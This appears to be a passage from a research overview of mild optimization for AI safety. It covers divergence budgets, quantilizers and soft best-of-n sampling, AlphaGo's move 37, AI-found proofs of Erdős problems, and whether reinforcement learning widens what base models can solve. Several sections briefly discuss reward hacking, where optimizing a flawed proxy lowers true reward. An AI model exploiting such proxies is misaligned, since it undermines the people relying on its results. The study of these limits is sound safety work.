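In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels reversed the gold model's ranking. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they test only the part of the rule that concerns data. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The study did not train a policy or use human judges.

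The practical advice is to set the divergence budget K at about ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget leaves gains unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization. With 300,000 comparisons, the formula gives 12.6 nats if p = 1 and 8.0 nats if only 1% of the responses are relevant.

For a quantilizer, the rule is to select no harder than one in pM. Each additional nat of divergence then requires 2.7 times as much data. A developer who went from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million could add 2.3 nats, which would raise the ceiling on the gain by about 9%.

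The advice is less precise than it appears. Developers have no direct measurement of p. Even with p = 1, the proof guarantees gains of the predicted order only up to about 6.7 nats for this dataset, while the upper bound allows for 13.3. The rule also covers only average reward, not rare harm. A quantilizer with a budget of 12.6 nats could multiply the expected harm of its base distribution by 300,000, however much data went into the proxy.

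### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

A KL-regularized policy gets the most reward possible for its divergence from the base distribution, but sampling from it exactly would require a sum over every possible text. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes an approximation. The developer draws n outputs as before, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the output's score. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows, it approaches a plain draw from the base distribution. For a fixed λ, the result converges to the KL-regularized policy with β = λ as n grows, and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

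In the battery laboratory, 100 draws are enough to come within 0.02 nats of the KL-regularized policy with β = 2. For β = 1, the same accuracy could take about 950 draws. At this lower β, optimization is stronger and depends more on rare high scorers, which can be picked only if they appear in the sample.

Ordinary best-of-n is sometimes noticeably less efficient. The paper gives an example with three outputs, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and score steeply higher the rarer they are. In this example, best-of-n falls well short of the optimal trade-off until n reaches about 50, while the soft version with a suitable λ stays close to it.

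Soft best-of-n also lets a developer set the amount of computation separately from the strength of optimization. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) points out that in best-of-n, more samples always mean more optimization, whereas a method with a fixed target can use extra computation to approximate that target more closely. With λ fixed, a developer can draw more samples without optimizing a flawed proxy beyond the level that λ sets. Aminian and colleagues find that the smoothing in soft best-of-n helps most when the proxy is poor.

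Soft best-of-n also has a safety benefit. It still returns only outputs that appear among its n draws, so it cannot make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. With n = 100, it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to one in 10,000 at most, whereas the exact KL-regularized policy has no such limit.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes *Best-of-Poisson*, a form of best-of-n in which n is drawn anew for each output, as one plus a Poisson random number with mean μ. The only setting is μ. The method's divergence is at most 0.007 nats greater than that of the optimal policy with the same average reward. This bound assumes that scores are uniformly distributed, which a developer can ensure by replacing each score with its rank. The method is then nearly optimal for rank, which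 can be quite different from raw value when a few outputs are worth far more than the rest.

The trade-off is optimal for the proxy reward, which can differ from the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward only rises, only falls, or changes direction once as these methods optimize harder. A developer who can obtain true scores for a sample of outputs can therefore search for a good setting easily. In one test with 60,000 responses, the proxy was accurate except in its top 5%, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Once n reached about 50, a well-chosen λ produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward across its whole range, the best setting was the unchanged base distribution.

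### What a small q costs in computation

A developer can sample from a quantilizer without any training. Beirami and colleagues analyse *rewind-and-repeat*, which draws outputs one at a time and stops at the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a share q of base outputs reach the threshold, the accepted output has exactly the same distribution as a quantilizer's. The procedure takes 1/q draws on average, and its divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/q) nats.

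The number of draws therefore grows exponentially with the divergence. A divergence of 4.6 nats takes 100 draws per output, 10 nats take about 22,000, and 13.8 nats take a million. If a detailed battery proposal cost one dollar to generate and score, each recommendation from a quantilizer with q of one in a million would cost a million dollars.

The threshold is also a difficulty, because a laboratory that accepts any proposal with a predicted gain above 5% doesn't know what q that implies, and so doesn't know how far its guarantee has weakened. It can make a rough estimate from the number of draws. Beirami and colleagues show that if the procedure stops at draw m, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. Stopping at the hundredth draw gives an estimate of 5.2 nats, though the estimate from any single run is very noisy.

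Best-of-n gains more reward than rewind-and-repeat for the same divergence, but less for the same average number of draws. For Gaussian scores, best-of-100 gains 2.51 standard deviations and uses 3.6 nats of divergence. Rewind-and-repeat with an average of 100 draws gains 2.67 standard deviations but uses 4.6 nats. If limited to 3.6 nats, it gains 2.31 standard deviations and needs 37 draws on average.

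### Moving the cost from use to training

*Distillation* avoids most of the computation per output. The developer trains a model to produce directly what best-of-n would have selected, so each output then needs only one draw.

The obvious way to train a model to imitate best-of-n sampling is to generate many best-of-n outputs and fine-tune the model on them. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports that this needs a great deal of data and brought only marginal improvement. Its alternative also uses the worst of the n samples, so that the model learns from the contrast. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), Amini, Vieira and colleagues instead minimize the divergence between the model and the best-of-n distribution. In their experiments on summarization and controlled text generation, best-of-n performed best. Their distilled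 model came closest to it, ahead of models trained by ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows why the methods of reinforcement learning apply to best-of-n sampling. The factor u^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) · ln u), so best-of-n is itself a KL-regularized policy whose reward is ln u, the logarithm of an output's rank, and whose β is 1/(n − 1). Since ln u can't rise above zero, an absurdly high proxy score earns no more reward than any other score that ranks first. Sessa and his co-authors at Google DeepMind conjecture, but do not prove, that this makes the method harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning.

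Training requires an estimate of each output's rank. Sessa and colleagues used 16 samples per prompt in their summarization experiments, which is too few to distinguish an output in the top tenth from one in the top millionth, and an error in the estimate matters more as n grows. They therefore train in small rounds, moving the model towards the best of two samples and then starting the next round from the improved model. Best-of-2 applied to best-of-2 is best-of-4, so twenty perfect rounds would amount to best-of-1,048,576.

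This compounding makes the divergence easy to underestimate. Each round's model diverges from the previous one by only 0.19 nats. Over twenty rounds, those divergences add up to 3.9 nats, but by the usual formula the final model is 12.9 nats from the original. A developer who wants to stay within a divergence budget must therefore measure from the original base distribution, not from the latest starting point.

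Distillation also weakens the guarantee. Best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, because it only selects from n of that model's samples. A model trained to imitate best-of-n only approximates this behaviour, and it may exceed this limit on outputs that rarely appeared in training, including the rare dangerous ones for which the limit mattered.

The compute needed for sampling had also discouraged developers from choosing a very small q, but after distillation each output takes the same compute whatever the n. Anyone who has the distilled model can also apply best-of-n to it again. Taking the best of 100 samples from a model that perfectly imitates best-of-100 is equivalent to best-of-10,000 on the original model, but takes only 100 draws.

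## Discoveries that a human-imitating model rates as nearly impossible

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played the most famous move in computer Go, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. According to Google, whose subsidiary DeepMind built the program, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing that move. Because AlphaGo contained an explicit model of human play, we can estimate that a quantilizer with the same model would have needed about as much selection as taking the best of 10,000 samples to find the move.

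### Move 37

AlphaGo modeled human play with its *policy network*, which gave a probability to every legal move. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the version that beat the European champion in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They trained the network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, adjusting it to give higher probability to the moves people had played. On new positions, its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time. The later version that played Lee Sedol was similar, but had larger networks and trained for longer.

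A second network, the *value network*, estimated who would win from a given position. It learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself, so it could recognize the worth of moves that people rarely play. A search combined the two networks by simulating many continuations. At each position, a simulation followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability under the policy network, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that took this move, and c is a constant. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

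The second term favours moves that people would play, but it fades as the search runs. If all moves look equally good, the search tries each roughly in proportion to P, and the bonus of a well-tried move shrinks to about c/√N. An untried move has a bonus of c · P · √N, which reaches the same level when N = 1/P, so the search first tries a 1-in-10,000 move after about 10,000 simulations. If the results are good, Q rises and the search keeps returning to the move, however improbable it was at the start.

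The policy network therefore influenced which moves AlphaGo searched first, but it did not cap the probability of the move AlphaGo finally played. A quantilizer's base distribution always sets such a cap, so a quantilizer that used the policy network as its base distribution would play move 37 with probability at most 0.0001/q.

| q | Highest possible chance of move 37 | Limit on expected harm, relative to the base distribution |
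|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 1% | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1,000 times |
| 1/5,000 | 50% | 5,000 times |
| 1/10,000 | 100% | 10,000 times |

The largest q that gives the move an even chance is 1/5,000, a divergence of 8.5 nats. By the bound on rare outputs, a policy without the quantilizer's cap could give it the same chance with a divergence of 3.9 nats. These figures are for a single move, and the increases in probability multiply over a game.

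A 1-in-10,000 move is less unusual than it sounds, because a typical position has about 250 legal moves. If 200 of them each had that probability, people would play one of them in 2% of positions, or more than once per player in a typical game. Google gives the same odds for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee Sedol played and which won him that game. The figure is also estimated by a network rather than measured by having many people play from the same position.

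The hard part of finding move 37 was recognizing that it was good, since a program can list all 250 possible moves. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone proved to be in exactly the right place. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value from self-play, and that a second AlphaGo, trained the same way, might never have explored such moves. Even a quantilizer with a q small enough to allow move 37 could have missed it if its proxy reward had come only from human judgments.

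### What AlphaGo Zero gained without human games

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after 36 hours of training it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

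Much of that margin probably came from better engineering. In separate tests, the new network design added about 1,200 Elo points; a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A closer comparison is AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and learning algorithm but started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11 and was rated 327 points higher. But Master had itself beaten top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games evidently did not keep it at human level, since nothing held its play close to those games afterwards.

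Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating the player trained on human moves within its first 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human Go, including standard corner sequences (*joseki*) and the main principles of openings and endgames. It learned *ladders*, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them early. It also discarded some human patterns after finding them. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, which is common among professionals, but it later came to prefer a new variation.

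An earlier version of AlphaGo had already revised this sequence. DeepMind explains that players had long considered the textbook version unsuitable for the opening because it gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the textbook exchanges and played the invasion early.

That is a small departure from human play, since it is a familiar sequence with a few moves missing. Every good game is a huge departure from random play, because choosing one definite move out of 250 takes 5.5 nats, and the 75 or so moves that a player makes in a game take 414. Whether a discovery is within reach can therefore depend on the base distribution.

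AlphaGo Zero's training also needed added randomness to explore. It used only 1,600 simulations per move, too few by the rule above to reach most moves that the network rated at 1 in 10,000. DeepMind therefore mixed noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, giving the noise a weight of one quarter. With 250 moves to choose from, the noise adds an average of 1 in 1,000 to each move's probability.

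### The probability of a text and the probability of its idea

Any particular long text, including a proof, has a tiny probability under a human-imitating model. If the model gives each token of a 1,000-token proof a probability of one half, the probability of that exact text is 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). A particular solution to a routine homework exercise could have the same probability, even though the model might solve such exercises nearly every time.

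A quantilizer's chance of success depends on the total probability of all acceptable outputs. Suppose an open problem can be solved by counting the same objects in two different ways. One in 1,000 of the model's outputs uses this approach, and one in five of those is a correct proof, so correct proofs have a total probability of 1 in 5,000. If the proxy reward ranks them above all other outputs, a quantilizer with q = 1/5,000 will always return a correct proof, and one with q = 1/1,000 will do so 20% of the time.

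The proof is no harder to reach than move 37, even though its exact text is far less probable, because only about 12 of the 1,000 bits needed to specify the text concern the mathematics. The rest specify details such as variable names and sentence order, where other choices would have worked equally well.

The gap is especially large for formal proofs, which mathematicians write in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was so much longer mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. It took far more work but needed no new central idea.

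A problem may also have several quite different solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study that found a mismatch between the Lean code and the accompanying paper in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI responded that its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, the probabilities of both count towards a human-imitating model's total probability of solving the problem.

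Ideas can be extremely improbable too, if they require a chain of unusual steps. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and the model would take each with a probability of 1 in 100, given the steps before it. The chain has a probability of 10^(−20), which corresponds to 46 nats. To have a 50% chance of producing it, a quantilizer would need a q of 2 × 10^(−20), and its limit on expected harm would be 5 × 10^19 times the expected harm of the base distribution. Allowing for different wordings does not raise the chain's probability, because the steps are choices about the mathematics.

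This calculation assumes that each step is still surprising after the previous ones, but one surprising step often makes the next ones natural. If only two of the ten steps have a probability of 1 in 100 and the other eight 1 in 2, the chain has a probability of about 1 in 2.6 million. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques solved other important problems. The first step had apparently been rare among mathematicians, but the steps that followed were much easier to find.

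### Programs that evolve their solutions

A search can reach the end of a long chain of steps with less computation if it keeps the best results after every step. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, keeps a population of short computer programs. It puts some of the best ones into a prompt, has a language model write a new version, runs that version and scores the result. High-scoring programs join the population and appear in later prompts. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest previously known set had 496.

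AlphaEvolve, a successor from 2025, applies the same approach to larger programs. It found a new way to multiply matrices, a discovery that Hassabis compares to move 37.

Suppose again that a solution requires ten improvements, each with a probability of 1 in 100 given the previous ones. Drawing complete chains from the original prompt would take 10^20 attempts on average. A search that keeps each improvement as soon as it appears needs about 100 draws per step, or 1,000 in total. Each new program is a fairly ordinary continuation of the last, yet the final program would have been almost impossible to draw at the start. Repeated rounds of distillation compound in the same way, but here the progress accumulates in the prompt while the language model stays the same.

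The saving depends on a score that rises along the way. If the first nine improvements don't change the score, the search has no basis for choosing which programs to keep and must find the whole chain by luck. A solution may also be more probable than any one path to it, since many paths can lead to the same program.

The same compounding weakens the safety guarantee. Choosing the best of 100 at each of ten steps takes only 1,000 draws, but it can make a harmful sequence up to 10^20 times as likely.

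Evolution may matter less as language models improve. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system from 2026, uses an evolutionary algorithm to coordinate several agents that write proofs for Lean to check. According to the news report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), it solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. A simpler agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, later solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones, so evolution mainly saved money on these problems. The simpler agent could correct its work after each check, so it too did more than draw complete proofs at random.

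Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

### Open problems in 2026

Readers can learn little about how probable an AI discovery was from its announcement, because companies rarely say how often their attempts fail. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, one of its researchers acknowledged that attempts on other major problems had failed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company did not say how many.

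The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark records failures as well as successes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs an online catalogue of Erdős's problems, selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Of the five models Adamczewski and Bloom tested, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

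They then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total. The last column gives their first impression of how many different arguments Astra found.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 1 |
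| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 3 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 3 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1 |

By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks solutions from any source, already listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

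Some of these discoveries were common for Astra. It solved problem 126 in all four attempts, which would be quite unlikely if its chance of success were much below one half. But its 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems produced no solution, so its average chance on those was probably below 2% per attempt.

### How probable the new proofs were

Astra's success rates do not show how likely a human-imitating model is to produce these proofs. OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning as well as on human text, and each attempt involves hours of drafting, calculation and checking, which makes it a search rather than a single sample from a base model.

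The human record puts only a weak upper limit on the chance that an attempt at Erdős Problem 1, which dates from 1931, succeeds. If mathematicians had made 1,000 independent attempts and all had failed, this would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of success per attempt was below about 0.3%. The true chance could be 1 in 10,000, in which case a quantilizer could find a proof with about as much optimization as move 37 required. It could also be 10^(−20), in which case no developer could find one by sampling complete proofs.

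Adamczewski and Bloom describe the proof of problem 548 as surprisingly short and elegant. The proof calculates the size of a certain collection exactly, bounds that size with a second argument, and compares the two. Mathematicians know this technique well, so the rare part may have been choosing what to count. Astra found three short, elementary proofs for problem 126, which suggests that the total probability of a solution is higher than the probability of any one proof would indicate. The proof of problem 571 is harder, and mathematicians have yet to work out how it relates to earlier research.

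Adamczewski and Bloom caution that novelty is hard to judge. Even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method, and experts may need time to tell whether an idea is new or a rearrangement of old ones.

Some discoveries may have depended mostly on someone asking a model the right question. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a claim that two earlier models, Sol and Fable, have since proved one of Astra's ten August results in their ordinary chat interfaces. The people who prompted them knew that a solution existed, which made the problem much more promising than an arbitrary open one.

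A better estimate would come from sampling many solutions from a model trained without reinforcement learning and counting the correct ones, as researchers do in pass@k studies. The model's training data would have to end before the solutions appeared. Calculating the probability of a published proof word by word would give too low an estimate, because it leaves out every other acceptable proof. The FrontierMath Erdős results include no such count, so the q that these discoveries would have required is unknown.

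Even a good estimate would cover only solving a problem that someone had already posed. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research. Hassabis likewise doesn't consider move 37 true invention, which for him would mean inventing a game as deep as Go. If a human-imitating model would pose a fruitful question one time in 1,000 and then solve it one time in 5,000, it would make the whole discovery one time in five million.

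## Whether reinforcement learning finds answers the base model would not

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming. It may work mainly by increasing the frequency of correct answers that the base model already gave occasionally. If so, a mildly optimizing agent could get most of the same benefit, because a moderate q is enough to select an answer that appears once in a hundred samples. But if training produces answers that the base model would almost never give, a developer who keeps a model close to its base distribution has to do without them.

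### What pass@k measures

Most of the experiments use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer and awards one point if it is correct and none otherwise. To find out whether the untrained model could have produced the same answers, researchers give it many attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

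pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@100 of 63%. Drawing exactly k samples would give a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k samples picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The average over a benchmark's problems, plotted against k, is a *coverage curve*.

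A base model can overtake its trained version as the number of attempts per problem grows. Suppose the base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54% on average and the base model 5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained model still solves only six.

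If a checker can recognize correct answers, best-of-k sampling succeeds exactly as often as pass@k indicates.

### Base models that catch up with their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and visual reasoning benchmarks. The trained versions did better when allowed few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. The base models included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

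They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, without a KL penalty, on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
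| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement in single attempts came in the first 150 training steps, with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by 4. Yue and colleagues write that base models "consistently" do better at large k, which slightly overstates these results. They tried six training algorithms, and at k = 256 the models trained with all six scored slightly above the base model on MATH500, as did three of the six on the Omni-MATH test problems.

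Lucky guesses are a problem for this method. The answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that looked guessable and read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had solved five of the six problems they could judge clearly with at least one valid argument. Programming problems are a more reliable test because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests, and their coverage curves had the same shape as those for mathematics.

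The base models also solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a listed range of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

Yue and colleagues went further and argued that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. For two AIME problems, they measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, token by token, and found them about as predictable as the base model's own most typical solutions. But two problems is a very small sample, and the measure averages over all of a solution's tokens, so it could miss a few improbable tokens on which the solution depends.

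### Drawing the gain out by sampling alone

If training only concentrates probability on answers that are already likely under the base model, a developer should be able to do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tried this by sampling each text with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the text's probability under the base model and α = 4. This is a KL-regularized policy with reward ln p and β = 1/(α − 1), so it optimizes only the base model's own confidence and uses no checker.

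This *power sampling* differs from the usual practice of lowering the temperature, which makes each token choice less random. Suppose one first word leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and another leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total. With α = 2, lowering the temperature favours the second word, because 0.6² is more than 0.4². Power sampling favours the first, because 0.4² is more than three times 0.2². It therefore tends to avoid openings that are likely overall but lead only to less likely texts.

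Nobody can compute these probabilities for every possible text, so the algorithm approximates them. It writes a passage, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable each version is. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC*, a sampler from 2026, matched or beat it in 13 of 16 comparisons and ran 7 to 40 times faster.

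The results below are for one attempt per problem. Karan and Du applied GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to mathematics problems only.

| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
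| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval (programming) | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from training, but lowering the temperature alone achieved 67%. Much of what training appeared to add there was therefore less random sampling. Power sampling's very large lead over the trained Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because that training run barely improved the model's performance in mathematics and worsened it in programming.

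Power sampling can't help a model make rare discoveries, because it makes improbable texts even less probable. With α = 4, a text that was ten times less probable than another becomes ten thousand times less probable. In Karan and Du's experiments, power sampling's coverage rose faster than the base model's as more samples were drawn, but ended at the same level.

### Zero success or low success

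Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. More steps alone are evidently not enough, since coverage fell over the 450 steps that Yue and colleagues ran. Any claim of a new ability depends on whether the base model's chance of success was zero or just low, and a finite sample can't establish that it was zero. If the base model fails all of 256 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

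*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) reports results of both kinds. On five types of generated puzzle, two models with 3 billion parameters started with success rates between 0.3% and 20%. Training with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-3B from 1.3% to 53% at sorting words alphabetically. The untrained model may already have been able to find most of these answers, since its pass@256 would have been 97% if every puzzle had that same 1.3% chance.

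Their other task was programming in Q, a terse language for financial databases that appears in little public code. The starting model, which had already trained on Q text, solved none of 136 problems in five attempts each. GRPO raised its success rate to 5.0%, or to 26.3% when the researchers added worked examples to some of the training prompts. The 680 failures are compatible with an initial rate of up to 0.4%, so even here the model may not have started from zero. It could improve without first solving a whole problem because the training gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The share of valid Q programs rose from 3% to 89%.

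Without partial credit, a problem has no effect on GRPO training if every attempt at it fails. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average, and when all of them fail, none is above average. With a success rate of one in 1,000 and eight attempts per group, all eight fail 99.2% of the time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. They sampled each problem 256 times to find those at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it with GRPO. They ran this cycle three times on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average pass@256 on AIME and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points.

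That is good evidence that training can extend a model's coverage, but the new methods presumably came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had higher coverage than its base model at every point on the curve. Reinforcement learning then makes the model reliable at using the methods it learned from the teacher.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

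A more direct approach is to change the base model's text as it writes and see how much of the gain from reinforcement learning appears. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts each, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Zhang and colleagues first tried power sampling, which brought no consistent gain. On AIME 2025 it did about as well as always taking the most probable token, and on AIME 2024 it did worse. It also doubled the share of responses that ended in repetition, to 13%. It helped on the easier MATH500, but for three pairs of models it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues measured from a base model that already ran at a reduced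 temperature. But even when measured from Karan and Du's own low-temperature results, their method recovered 61% of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The main intervention, *RL-replace*, runs both models on the same text and compares their most probable next tokens at each position. If the tokens match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the trained model's choice is used instead. They differed at only about 4% of positions, yet the intervention recovered 90.5% of the gain.

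Every response from RL-replace began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, so Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of this opening from the effect of the later tokens.

| Condition | Pass@1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own favourite token wherever the two models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
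| RL-replace | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

So one word accounts for about a third of the gain. The later tokens add another 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain, although some of their effect may depend on the opening. Most of those 5.2 points disappear when the base model's most likely token replaces the trained model's, so they don't come merely from sampling less randomly at difficult points.

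The trained model also writes "Wait" far more often than the base model and then checks its work. Simple rules that inserted such words made results worse. For example, forcing "Wait" after certain section headings lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful RL-replace responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

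The two models diverge most where the base model is least certain, which makes those positions easy to predict. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Sample Where You Struggle* that power sampling departs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain points. The base model lacks a way to tell which token to choose at these points.

With more attempts, the base model caught up with the trained one again, but RL-replace went beyond both:

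| Qwen3-4B | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| RL-replace | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

At k = 256, RL-replace's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The pattern was the same with Qwen3-8B. Only final answers were graded, so some successes at large k may be lucky guesses.

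Zhang and colleagues conclude that training leads to useful choices at a small number of points, and that a model can adopt most of them without losing as much variety as the trained model did. They do not claim that training creates reasoning the base model could never produce. The decisions described in their subtitle as ones "the base model would not make" are those it does not rank first but could still make by chance.

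But those chances multiply across a response. The base model prefers some other token at every replacement, so it gives the chosen one a probability of at most one half, and each replacement adds at least 0.69 nats of divergence. RL-replace responses average 6,217 tokens, of which 4%, or about 250, are replacements, so an average response is at least 170 nats from the base model. The rule that Aouad and colleagues propose would allow about 13 nats for a proxy trained on 300,000 comparisons.

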